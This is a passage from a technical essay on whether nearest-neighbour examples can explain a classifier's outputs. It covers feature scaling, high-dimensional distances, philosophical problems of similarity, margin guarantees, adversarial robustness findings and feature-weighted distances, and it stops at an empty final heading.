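| Both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B (wrong label) |

Multiplying the second feature by 0.01 converts years to centuries and changes the nearest neighbour from B to A, although the houses are the same. The last row rescales the features, assuming that stations are up to 10 kilometres away and houses up to 100 years old. Hüllermeier rescaled features in this way to give them all about the same influence, which he considered critically important. Here, rescaling makes B the nearest neighbour again, which is wrong because one of the features has no bearing on the label and should not have equal influence.

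Smoothness can't determine which house to show either. If a function η satisfies a Hölder condition with age in years, it also satisfies one with age in centuries, though L may be up to 100ᵃ times as large. The assumption in its general form therefore holds in both units or in neither. Only the size of L, or a direct count of mismatched neighbours, distinguishes a good scale from a bad one.

### Missing and irrelevant features

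A gap in the records can produce the constant η = 0.6. Suppose a house is "high" exactly when its roof is sound, 60% of roofs are sound whatever the floor area and number of bedrooms, and the records don't mention roofs. Every label then has a definite cause, yet two houses that look identical in the records share a label only 52% of the time. Adding the state of the roof to the records lowers R* from 40% to 0. The Cover–Hart limit therefore depends on which features the records contain, and a k-NN model can come close to the limit and still be of little use.

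A missing feature causes more errors when it changes over time. If a storm leaves only 20% of roofs sound, most new houses are "low", but most of their stored neighbours were labelled "high" before the storm. This breaks the condition that old and new houses come from the same distribution, and the recorded features would not show the change.

Recording more features can help, but each one adds a term to the distance, whether or not it is relevant. Suppose one relevant feature and m irrelevant ones all vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The relevant feature can add at most 1 to the squared distance between two houses. The irrelevant ones together add m/6 on average, and this sum varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 0.2√m. With 25 irrelevant features the standard deviation is about 1, so chance differences in them affect the squared distance about as much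 as the largest possible difference in the relevant feature. Hüllermeier notes that irrelevant features can badly harm methods of this kind and that weighting the features can greatly improve them. Nugent and Cunningham used local weights for this purpose.

### Distances in many dimensions

Even if every feature is relevant, a large number of them weakens the assumption. For data that are not too thin anywhere, Gadat and colleagues prove that the error of a k-NN model exceeds R* by at most a constant times

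n^( −(1 + b)/(2 + d) )

where n is the number of examples, d the number of features, and b a measure of how rare inputs with η near ½ are. With b = 1, reducing this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples if there are two features, a million times as many if there are ten, and 100 billion times as many if there are twenty. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta point out that this rate is the best possible under such assumptions, so no other classifier could offer a better general guarantee. A network that classifies photographs well from thousands of pixel values is presumably benefiting from more than smoothness in pixel distance.

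The distances themselves also lose their meaning. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, prove that if the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their average as features accumulate, then the farthest example eventually lies hardly farther away than the nearest. In symbols, if

Var( dᵖ / E[dᵖ] ) → 0

for some fixed power p, where d is now the distance between a new input and a random example, then for any ε > 0 the probability that the largest distance is at most (1 + ε) times the smallest tends to 1. Independent features satisfy the condition. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two random points has a standard deviation of 118% of its average when there is one feature, 12% when there are a hundred and 1.2% when there are ten thousand. Independence isn't necessary, and Beyer and colleagues give an example in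 which every feature is correlated with every other and the condition still holds.

They also simulated a million examples and 1,000 new inputs. With one feature, the farthest example was around ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten features it was around ten times as far away, and with twenty only four times. The correlated features gave almost the same results as independent ones.

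The effect was weaker but still present in a real collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. For 15% of the query images, at least half the collection was no more than three times as far away as the nearest neighbour. When distances are this similar, a small measurement error or a slight change in the distance formula can change which neighbour is shown.

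The theorem has important exceptions. If a hundred features all derive from two underlying quantities, distances behave as they would with two features, and they did so in the simulations. Distances also stay informative when the data form tight clusters and the new input falls inside one of them. Beyer and colleagues describe this as the ideal case of classification, in which each cluster is a class. The members of the input's cluster are then clearly closer to it than everything else. A neighbour explanation would show the right label, but its choice of examples would be close to arbitrary because the order of distances within the cluster means little.

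### Popular neighbours

Radovanović and colleagues examine another effect of dimension by counting, for each example, how many others have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, but the counts become very uneven as the number of features grows. In random data with 10,000 points and k = 5, the skewness of the counts (0 for a symmetrical distribution) rose from 0.12 with three features to 1.5 with twenty and 5.4 with a hundred. A few examples, which they call hubs, appear in a great many lists of neighbours, and many others appear in almost none.

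Hubs arise because some points lie nearer the centre of the data than others. In many dimensions, being even slightly nearer the centre brings a point closer to nearly every other point. Across the 50 real datasets, the skewness rose with the number of features (rank correlation 0.62). Compressing the data into fewer features made little difference until so few remained that useful information was probably lost too. In a housing system with many features, the same few houses could therefore appear in the explanations of thousands of valuations because they lie near the centre of the data, without being especially similar to any of the houses they explain.

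A hub does the most harm when its label differs from the labels of the inputs it appears beside. To find the source of these mismatches, Radovanović and colleagues grouped each dataset into clusters and measured how often two members of a cluster had different labels. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the share of mismatched neighbours, while the dimension of the data had no significant correlation with that share. Neighbours' labels mismatch when different classes occupy the same cluster, which is a failure of the similarity assumption. High dimension doesn't cause mismatches by itself, but it tends to concentrate them in the hubs, so one mislabelled or untypical house could spoil many explanations.

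### Similar in what respect?

Scales, missing features and irrelevant features all raise an older philosophical problem. Goodman (2020) argues that similarity means little until someone specifies the respects in which things are similar. His essay, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, is a French translation of one that had appeared in English by 1972. He gives the example of bags at an airport, where which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A bystander may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination.

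Goodman applies the same argument to prediction. He argues that the future will resemble the past in some way, whatever happens. If several measurements lie on a straight line, a new point on that line resembles them, but so does a point anywhere else, because some curve passes through it and all the others. The principle that the future resembles the past therefore gives no reason to prefer one prediction over another. "Similar houses have similar labels" has the same defect until someone chooses a distance measure.

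Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem shows that we can't avoid the choice by counting every property that two things share, because any two distinct things share the same number. By this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Suppose houses are either large or small and either old or new, which makes four types. A property is any way of picking out some of the types, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties. A large old house and a large new one share four of them: "large", "large or old", "large or new", and the trivial property that every house has. A large old house and a small new one also share four: "large if and only if old", "large or new", "small or old", and the trivial one. Every other pair of types shares four as well.

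Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, applies the same general theorem to this case and to Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. In both cases the result depends on which descriptions count as basic. Denying that "large if and only if old" is a genuine property doesn't remove this dependence, because a person who started with "large" and "large if and only if old" as the two basic features could define "old" from them just as easily, and would find "old" the contrived one.

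Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls the conclusion that all pairs are equally similar barely believable. He keeps the idea that similarity depends on shared properties but weights the properties by how natural or important they are. Goodman had considered weighting by importance and objected that importance varies with context and interests. This objection is less damaging for a classifier than for a philosopher who wants one similarity relation for every purpose, because the classifier's task supplies the context. For example, a building's valuation depends on its floor area, not its owner's surname. The weights in a distance formula are weights of this kind, so whoever sets them decides which inputs count as similar.

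Goodman also remarks that the word "similar" becomes unnecessary once we specify in what respect things are similar. Two houses that are similar in floor area just have about the same floor area. The similarity assumption then becomes the empirical claim that houses with about the same floor area tend to have the same label, which anyone can check by counting how often their labels differ. What people know about houses and floor areas supports this claim, and no general principle about similar things adds to that support.

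The assumption is informative only for a distance that can be computed without already knowing the label probabilities. If the distance between two houses is defined as the difference between their probabilities of being "high", η satisfies the Hölder condition with L = 1 and a = 1 for any dataset. The mere existence of a suitable distance therefore doesn't justify choosing any particular neighbour. Some distances fit the assumption much better than others. In a video task, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) found in *Shoring Up the Foundations* that labels varied more smoothly when distance was measured on a large network's representations than on raw pixels.

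Hüllermeier suggests using the strength of the similarity profile as a criterion for choosing the similarity measure. This is a sensible way to find a good distance, but it makes a high rate of matching labels among the stored houses weaker evidence for the assumption. A designer who adjusts the weights until stored neighbours share their labels has made the assumption true of those houses, and must test it on new houses to find out whether it holds more widely.

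## Whether the assumption justifies the substitution

Suppose a designer has found a distance measure under which new houses nearly always have the same label as their closest neighbours in the records. That finding is about houses, so using those neighbours to explain a network's valuation requires a further argument, because the network might give similar houses quite different valuations.

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, sketches such an argument in a few sentences. He suggests that a k-NN model could serve as a surrogate for a model of another type because most learning methods obey the regularity assumption behind reasoning from similarity. A decision boundary, he writes, is more likely to leave two similar objects on the same side than to separate them, although exceptions necessarily exist. If the argument starts from the labels instead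 of the learning method, it has five steps:

1. Similar inputs tend to have the same label.
2. So a k-NN model predicts the labels well.
3. The target model also predicts the labels well.
4. So the two models agree on most inputs.
5. So the nearest neighbours explain the target model's outputs.

### From similar labels to an accurate k-NN model

Even if similar houses have similar labels, a k-NN model needs enough stored examples, a suitable distance and labels that the recorded features can predict in order to be accurate. Anyone with labelled houses that the model has not stored can measure its error rate. The rest of the argument uses only that rate, so once it is measured, the argument hardly needs the similarity assumption. The assumption may still explain why the rate is low, and it gives some reason to expect a low rate on new houses from the same market.

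A low average also doesn't show where the errors are. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove a lower limit on how often a k-NN model differs from the best possible classifier. Suppose "high" is the more probable label for a house, but the average probability of "high" among the houses around it is no more than ½ + 1/√k, which is 0.6 for k = 100. Then the k-NN model outputs "low" with at least some fixed probability, however many examples it stores. Such houses are typically near the decision boundary, and their owners have the most reason to ask why their house got one label rather than the other.

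### How far two accurate models must agree

Let f(x) be the target model's label for an input x, h(x) the k-NN model's label and y the true label. If both models are right, they agree. They can therefore disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so

P(f ≠ h) ≤ P(f ≠ y) + P(h ≠ y)

With error rates of 4% and 9%, the models disagree on at most 13% of inputs. The bound holds for any two models and any number of labels, provided both error rates come from the same population. The step from accuracy to agreement is therefore valid.

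With only two labels, the models also agree wherever both are wrong, which gives an exact formula:

P(f ≠ h) = P(f ≠ y) + P(h ≠ y) − 2 · P(both wrong)

Suppose the target model is wrong on 40 of 1,000 inputs, the k-NN model is wrong on 90, and both are wrong on 10.

| | k-NN model right | k-NN model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model right | 880 | 80 | 960 |
| Target model wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
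| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The models agree on 880 + 10 = 890 inputs, or 89%. But on the 40 inputs that the target model gets wrong, they agree on only 10, or 25%. On the other 30, most of the neighbours have the opposite label to the one they are supposed to explain. People most want an explanation when the model is wrong, for example when an owner disputes a valuation or an engineer tries to trace the error.

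The error rates alone don't determine this 25%, because the number of shared errors could be anything from 0 to 40. Over that range, overall agreement varies only from 87% to 95%, while agreement on the target model's errors varies from 0% to 100%. Showing that both models are accurate therefore doesn't establish whether they agree on the target model's mistakes.

Low agreement on errors also occurs with models other than k-NN. In *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, Bahri and Jiang (2021) trained the same network five times on the same data, so the copies differed only because of random factors such as their starting weights. They then compared every pair of copies on new inputs.

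| Task | Labels | Accuracy | Copies disagree | Where the first copy is right | Where the first copy is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photographs | 10 | 86.6% | 14.6% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 63.4% |
| Smiling or not smiling | 2 | 89.7% | 7.3% | 4.1% | 35.3% |
| Phishing websites | 2 | 96.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 29.1% |

With ten labels, two copies can both be wrong and still give different labels, which explains some of the gap between the digit tasks and the other two. But even with two labels, the second copy did not reproduce about a third of the first copy's errors. A retrained copy is about as close to the target as a separately trained model can get, so a k-NN model that stores recorded labels is unlikely to do better.

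A surrogate that stores the target model's outputs copies the target's errors on the training examples, so it might also reproduce the target's errors on new inputs. Whether it does depends on how the target model treats neighbouring inputs, and the five steps contain no premise about that.

### Regular labels and regular models

The substitution requires the target model to treat neighbouring houses alike. The similarity assumption is about the houses' true labels, and either condition can hold without the other.

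Suppose a house is "high" exactly when it is larger than 100 square metres. A classifier applies this threshold, but reverses its output whenever the third and fourth decimals of the floor area are both 7. This happens for about one house in a hundred, so the classifier is 99% accurate. A k-NN model with plenty of stored houses errs only very close to the threshold, so the two models agree on nearly 99% of houses. Yet every house is within a hundredth of a square metre of a floor area where the classifier reverses its output. Nobody would build this classifier deliberately, but it satisfies the first four steps of the argument. High accuracy limits the share of inputs that a model gets wrong, but not how finely those inputs are scattered among the others.

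The opposite case is the market where every house has a 60% probability of being "high". A classifier that always outputs "high" is perfectly regular there, yet 40% of the neighbours are recorded as "low".

Hüllermeier's version avoids this problem because its assumption is about the learning method. As he words it, though, the assumption is too weak, since with two labels even inputs drawn at random get the same output at least half the time. To be useful, it would have to relate the chance that two inputs share an output to the distance between them. Hüllermeier considers this difficulty from the user's point of view, asking how similar a case must be to serve as an explanation.

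### How close the neighbours must be

For a model that computes a score, this question has an exact answer. Suppose the target model outputs "high" if g(x) is positive and "low" if it is negative, and that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Suppose also that all k neighbours of x lie within a distance r. If g(x) is positive, then every neighbour u has a score of

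g(u) ≥ g(x) − L · d(x, u) ≥ g(x) − L · r

This is positive whenever g(x) is greater than L · r. The same reasoning applies to negative scores with the signs reversed. So if

|g(x)| > L · r

the target model is certain to give all k neighbours the label that it gives x.

Suppose a house has a score of 0.6 and the model has L = 2. If the neighbours lie within r = 0.25, the guarantee holds, because L · r = 0.5 and no neighbour can score below 0.1. If they lie within r = 0.4, then L · r = 0.8, so a neighbour could score as low as −0.2 and get the label "low". The guarantee holds for any distance below |g(x)|/L, which is 0.3 here. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change this distance, because L would also be ten times as large.

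The linear classifier from the first housing table had the score x₁ + x₂ − 5, for which L is √2. The new house at (3, 3) scored 1, so the guarantee covers points within 1/√2 = 0.71 of it, which is also its exact distance from the decision boundary. Its three nearest neighbours were at distances of 1.00, 1.41 and 2.00, so the guarantee covers none of them, and the classifier labelled one of them "low".

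*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses the same relation between score and L to calculate how much an input can change before a network's output could flip. It applies this to large networks, so the condition is not limited to toy models. The condition can also be applied to the stored example's score. Dasgupta and colleagues consider letting an example explain only inputs within a fixed distance τ of it, which users can check without seeing the rest of the collection. If the absolute value of the example's score exceeds L · τ, every input it explains gets the same output, and the explanation is perfectly consistent in their sense.

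The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that splits the space halfway between two training points. Its output jumps at the boundary, so no finite L covers the whole space, but it is completely regular away from the boundary. For a neighbour explanation, L only has to hold within a distance r of the input.

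### What recorded labels require in addition

The guarantee applies to the target model's outputs for the neighbours. If the display shows their recorded labels instead, the model must also have classified all k neighbours correctly for every label to match the output, or more than half of them for just the vote to match.

A network that fits its training data perfectly meets this requirement automatically, but its L may be large. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* points out that when close training examples have different labels, the score of any model that fits them must change steeply. Suppose two houses 0.1 apart have different recorded labels, and the model gives them scores of 0.6 and −0.6. Then L is at least 12 in that area, and the guarantee for either house extends no further than 0.05.

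The similarity assumption does bear on the target model here. Where close examples often have different labels, no model can both fit them and change slowly. Where differently labelled examples are far apart, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that some model can do both. If inputs with different labels are always at least 2ρ apart, they define the score

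g(x) = (distance to the nearest "low" input − distance to the nearest "high" input) / 2ρ

This score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1 on every real input, and it changes by at most 1/ρ per unit of distance.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether real images are far enough apart. In CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, even the closest two training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one value. That is about seven times the largest change that standard robustness tests allow. Accurate and regular classifiers therefore seem possible for such images, but the networks they trained did not achieve both. The score in their proof resembles a nearest-neighbour rule but uses all possible inputs instead of a stored sample. The proof therefore shows that something like a k-NN model could be regular, but not whether a trained network is.

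*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against assuming that training will find such a model. Its theorem concerns a family of problems in which a learning method always finds a perfectly accurate linear classifier and a perfectly robust classifier also exists. The existence of the robust classifier doesn't imply that any method can learn it from the data.

### Small changes that flip the output

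An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a model mislabels it. In the most familiar kind, the change is too small for people to notice. If a change of size ε flips the output, the score crosses zero within that distance, so L is at least |g(x)|/ε and the guarantee can't extend beyond ε. For example, if the score is 0.6 and a change of size 0.01 flips the output, L is at least 60.

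More than a decade of work has reduced this weakness without removing it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. A standard network labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. One of the most robust still labels 71.07% correctly under the same attack. A guarantee for neighbours would have to cover much larger changes, because stored photographs that are not near-duplicates of the input differ from it by far more than 8/255.

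Salvatore and colleagues also examined which images a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was this confident. For the standard network, the resulting images still looked like noise, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. They argue that the region of images the network confidently labels "cat" is so extensive that every photograph of a dog lies close to it. Across the 18 networks, the more robust ones had confident regions of lower dimension, though even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions. This correlation is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

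These findings rule out a useful guarantee for such networks, but they don't show that the networks label real neighbours inconsistently. An attacker searches for the worst direction, and stored photographs rarely lie in that direction. The network may well label all five neighbours of a dog photograph "dog", even though an image nearly identical to the photograph gets the label "cat". The display would then be accurate about the five neighbours but a poor guide to how the network labels the inputs between them.

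The display of neighbours fails for the altered image. The change is so small that the nearest neighbours are usually the same dogs as before, so the k-NN model outputs "dog" while the network outputs "cat". The neighbours therefore contradict the network's output in a case where the network is wrong.

### Real changes that leave the output unmoved

Networks also fail in the opposite direction, by keeping the same output when the true class has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed this with a network that can run backwards, from its final numbers to the image. Only 1,000 of these numbers determine the network's probabilities for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with all the others from a second, then ran the network backwards.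 The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first. This network was about as accurate as some standard ones, and a similar attack on an ordinary network also succeeded.

They trace the failure to the training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the labels, whether or not it uses every feature that bears on them. A few highly predictive features can be enough. In the housing case, a network could learn to use only floor area and ignore a collapsed roof.

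Excessive invariance doesn't violate the margin condition. A model that always gives the same score has L = 0 and meets the condition for every neighbour at any distance. However, excessive invariance can make the model's outputs disagree with the true labels. If a change turns a "high" house into a "low" one, its new neighbours may all have the recorded label "low" while the network still outputs "high". If the network ignores the same feature in those neighbours, storing its own outputs would make their labels agree with its output for the changed house, but only by labelling them "high" as well.

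Training a network to withstand small changes can make this problem worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its correct output when each pixel value changed by up to 0.4. They then altered images within this limit to make people see a different digit. This worked for 37% of the images altered by an automated method and 88% of those altered by hand. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the first set and 12% of the second, because the guarantee kept its output at the original digit.

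The cause is a distance that doesn't match the labels. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that moves an input into another class. A model that keeps its output constant over a radius smaller than ε* may still change its output after a larger change that doesn't alter the input's class. If the radius is larger than ε*, the model must mislabel the nearest member of the other class. Avoiding both errors requires a distance under which every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, since a k-NN model with k = 1 would make no mistakes using it. Reducing L under a poor distance therefore makes the model's outputs more uniform among neighbours without making them correct.

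Robust training still leaves much of the input space unconstrained. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four robust ImageNet classifiers that label 71% to 80% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 42% to 62% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each received different labels from two of the classifiers, and asked 60 people to choose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to separate it from another classifier. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches each choice, so the result shows that none of the four did clearly better than the others.

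The results for 17 further robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers matched people's choices 61% to 73% of the time, whereas the majority choice of other people predicted them 86% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these classifiers matched people better. Their explanation is that robust training fixes a classifier's outputs only within a very small distance of natural images and does not directly determine where the boundaries should lie beyond that distance. An input's nearest stored neighbours are generally farther from it than that.

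### Dodge's charge of unsoundness

In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) conjectures that it is "a bad idea" to use neighbour explanations for any model other than a k-NN model or something similar. Apart from users' apparent dislike of these explanations, Dodge's main objection is that they are unsound in the sense of Kulesza and colleagues, because they imply a structure that the classifier doesn't have.

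Dodge's most striking evidence comes from an earlier study of a classifier that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. One explanation was that the training data contained 10 people identical to the defendant, 6 of whom had reoffended. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the label that the classifier output. Dodge calls the explanations in these cases self-refuting because they are evidence against the classifier's output.

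A classifier gives identical inputs identical outputs, so with r = 0 the margin condition holds for every score other than zero. The contradictions must therefore come from the recorded labels. Using the classifier's own outputs instead would have hidden the conflict, because those outputs would all have been the same. A contradiction also doesn't prove the classifier wrong. If the data contain only three identical people and one of them reoffended, the classifier's training on thousands of others may justify a different output.

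Dodge also objects that neighbour explanations leave out the decision boundary. Two inputs the same distance apart may receive the same label far from the boundary but different labels near it, and the display looks the same in either case. This objection applies even when all the labels match. Since |g(x)|/L determines how far the guarantee extends, a display that gives only the distances to the neighbours omits information a reader needs to judge them.

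Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, replies to Dodge directly. He first argues that neighbours suit only domains in which similar problems have similar solutions. One of the studies Dodge cites explained car insurance decisions by describing a similar driver who had had an accident. Accidents depend heavily on chance, so Leake thinks people were right to be sceptical, and he expects property valuation to be a better fit. In such a domain, he argues, accurate past cases can on average give assurance about the outcome of a decision, though not about the process behind it. This is a reasonable defence of showing neighbours, but it relies on the k-NN model being accurate, and Leake concedes Dodge's point about soundness by giving up the claim that the neighbours explain the target model.

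Leake's other reply applies when the similarity measure depends on the factors the target model uses, as in the paired systems that Keane and Kenny survey. He holds that the neighbours then explain the result and, to some degree, the process. He adds that only explanations that address the process can establish trust in a system, though any kind may establish trust in a single answer.

Such a measure makes the margin condition easier to meet. If a network's output doesn't depend on the age of a house, removing age from the distance brings in neighbours that are closer in the features that matter, so r falls while L stays the same. The display also begins to reflect which features the network uses, but it doesn't show how the network combines them, and the network still doesn't use stored houses to classify a new one. Dodge's objection therefore still applies unless the display is presented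 as showing only that the network treats these houses and the new one alike, and someone has checked that it does.

### Agreement without a shared process

The argument's final step, from agreement to explanation, would fail even if the two models agreed far more often than they do. Two models that both predict the true labels well must agree on most inputs because they have the same target, whatever each computes. Two students with high marks in an arithmetic test will likewise have mostly the same answers, even if one counted on her fingers and the other used a calculator.

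If the two models' errors were independent, both would be right on 0.96 × 0.91 = 87.4% of the 1,000 inputs and both wrong on 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.4%, so they would agree on 87.7%. They actually agreed on 89%. The models' accuracy therefore accounts for all but about one percentage point of the agreement, and a shared process is only one possible explanation for the rest. Models that work quite differently can fail on the same photograph because it is blurred or because its recorded label is wrong.

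Agreement can also fall sharply on inputs unlike those the models learned from. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional classifiers, all high-ranking robust models for the same task. On the specially generated pictures, a pair of them agreed on average only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices between the two labels. The two house models that used different features would also disagree on houses that break the pattern in the records.

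The inference also supports other explanations as strongly as it supports the neighbours, and they can't all correctly describe how the network values a house. Suppose a small decision tree that never uses the number of bedrooms is wrong on 9% of houses, the same as the k-NN model. It too must agree with the network on at least 87% of houses, so by the same reasoning its rules explain the network's outputs. So would the reasons of a surveyor with the same error rate, which might include the smell of damp, something the network can't detect.

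## Measuring similarity with the model's own representations

The argument from similar houses to a network's valuation fails partly because the network may not treat similar houses alike. The usual fix is to measure similarity with the network's own representations. Two houses then count as similar if the network computes nearly the same numbers from them, however much they differ in age or floor area.

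### Neighbours in a hidden layer

In the simplest version, which Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999, the software compares the new input's vector at a chosen layer with the stored vectors of all the training examples and displays the k closest examples.

Using each model's own representation solves the problem of the two house models that give the same labels for different reasons, because each model gets its own neighbours. Model A uses only floor area and Model B only the number of bedrooms, so the simplest representation for each is that one number. For the altered house at (2, −2), the three stored houses closest in floor area are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3), all labelled "high", which matches Model A's output. The three closest in bedrooms are (−3, −2), (−1, −1) and (−1, −3), all labelled "low", which matches Model B's.

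At the last hidden layer there is also a guarantee. The network's score there is linear, g(x) = w · h(x) + b, where h(x) is the representation, so

|g(x) − g(x′)| = |w · (h(x) − h(x′))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The constant L in the margin condition is therefore ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, which anyone with access to the network can calculate. The guarantee covers every stored house whose distance from the new one, measured at that layer, is less than |g(x)|/‖w‖.

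The choice of layer makes a large difference. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, took 1,000 test images, split equally among the classes, and found each one's nearest training image at several layers. They measured distance by the angle between vectors and counted how often the neighbour's label matched the network's output. For CIFAR-10 they used a Wide-ResNet, an image network with many units per layer.

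| Layer of the CIFAR-10 network | Agreement with k = 1 |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.328 |
| After the three main blocks | 0.756 |
| After averaging over the image | 0.877 |
| Final layer | 0.881 |

With 1,000 images, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so the last two rows are effectively equal. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, agreement rose only from 0.962 at the first layer to 0.998 at the last. Images that look alike usually show the same digit, so the deeper layers had little room to improve agreement.

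The final layer of a standard Wide-ResNet outputs the ten class scores, and the largest determines the label. Searching at that layer therefore means looking for training images with similar outputs. Agreement was still only 0.881, which is possible because two very similar sets of scores can have different top classes. For example, scores of 5.0 for "cat" and 4.9 for "dog" point in almost the same direction as 4.9 and 5.0. The disagreements should therefore be most common among images that are hard for the network to classify. Because of these results, Yadav and Chaudhuri used the final layer in a further experiment, where they removed the neighbours and retrained the network.

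### Weighting the input features

A hidden-layer distance doesn't tell the owner which features made two houses similar. The older alternative keeps the original features and takes only their weights from the network:

d(q, x) = √( Σ |wᵢ| · (qᵢ − xᵢ)² )

where q is the new input, x a stored example and wᵢ the weight of feature i. A feature that the network ignores should get a weight near zero and stop affecting the search.

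One way to get a single weight for a feature across all inputs is to set the feature to zero and record the change in output, as the South Korean group did. Another is to raise and lower the feature by about 20% and add up the changes. A third is to multiply, for each hidden unit, the connection weight from the feature to the unit by the connection weight from the unit to the output, and then sum the products.

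The third method can fail completely on the quadrant problem, where the label depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The four-unit network that solves it computes the score |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|. The products for the four hidden units are 1, −1, −1 and 1 for x₁, and 1, −1, 1 and −1 for x₂. Both sets sum to zero, so the method treats both features as irrelevant, although the network needs both.

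Weights that change from input to input avoid this cancellation but can cause another error. Near the input (2, 3) the score equals 2x₁, so a linear model fitted there gives x₁ a weight of 2 and x₂ a weight of 0. These weights are correct for small changes to (2, 3), but the search applies them to all stored examples, however far away. It therefore places the example (2, −3) at distance zero from the input, even though the network gives it the opposite label.

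According to Keane and Kenny, the Korean group found that local weights worked much better than global ones. But the group trained a network specifically to produce its local weights, so the result doesn't show that local weights extracted from an ordinary classifier work as well.

### Comparing contributions

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) proposed comparing inputs by what each feature adds to the model's output. In a linear model, the contribution of feature i is its weight times its value, cᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. In the four-pixel image, for example, the second pixel contributed −115.5 to the cat score. The method computes a vector of these contributions for the new input and every training example, then runs an ordinary k-NN search on the vectors.

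A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, so the contributions have to be estimated. Kenny and Keane tried three existing techniques that pass the output backwards through the network and divide it among the features. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, performed best. For the quadrant network, with zero as the reference, the contributions are (4, 0) at (2, 3), (2, 0) at (1, 4) and (−4, 0) at (2, −3). The table compares the distances from (2, 3).

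| Distance | To (1, 4), same label | To (2, −3), opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted features | 1.41 | 6.00 |
| Global weights from the connections | 0 | 0 |
| Local linear weights | 1.41 | 0 |
| Contributions | 2.00 | 8.00 |

The contributions differ between the two stored examples because they are calculated separately for each one, while the local weights describe the network's behaviour only around the new input.

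Kenny and Keane tested seven ways of extracting weights or contributions from networks with one hidden layer, using seven standard datasets. Here are four of the distances they compared, with the agreement between the network and the k-NN model on test data.

| Dataset | Labels | Unweighted | Set-to-zero weights | Local linear weights | DeepLIFT contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 positions | more than 2 | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
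| Thyroid disease | more than 2 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Nursery applications | more than 2 | 0.790 | 0.966 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Census incomes | 2 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Credit defaults | 2 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Bank marketing | 2 | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.967 |
| Breast tumours | 2 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Mean | | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.990 |

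The local linear weights are Nugent and Cunningham's method, which Kenny and Keane ran with LIME's code. They tried two global methods on all seven datasets, and on average the local linear weights did worse than both, so the advantage of local methods in this experiment came entirely from contributions. Some of the differences rest on very few cases. The scores for breast tumours are all multiples of 1/57, which suggests a test set of 57, and the rise from 0.895 to 0.983 would then be five cases.

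A second experiment, on image networks, compared a baseline of plain hidden-layer distance with the contributions of the same hidden units. Mean agreement over five tests rose from 0.849 with the baseline to 0.996 with contributions. The hardest test used a 572-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet, to turn CIFAR-10 images into 1,000 features, and trained a small classifier on them. Agreement was 0.705 with the baseline and 0.984 with contributions.

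### What the near-perfect scores measure

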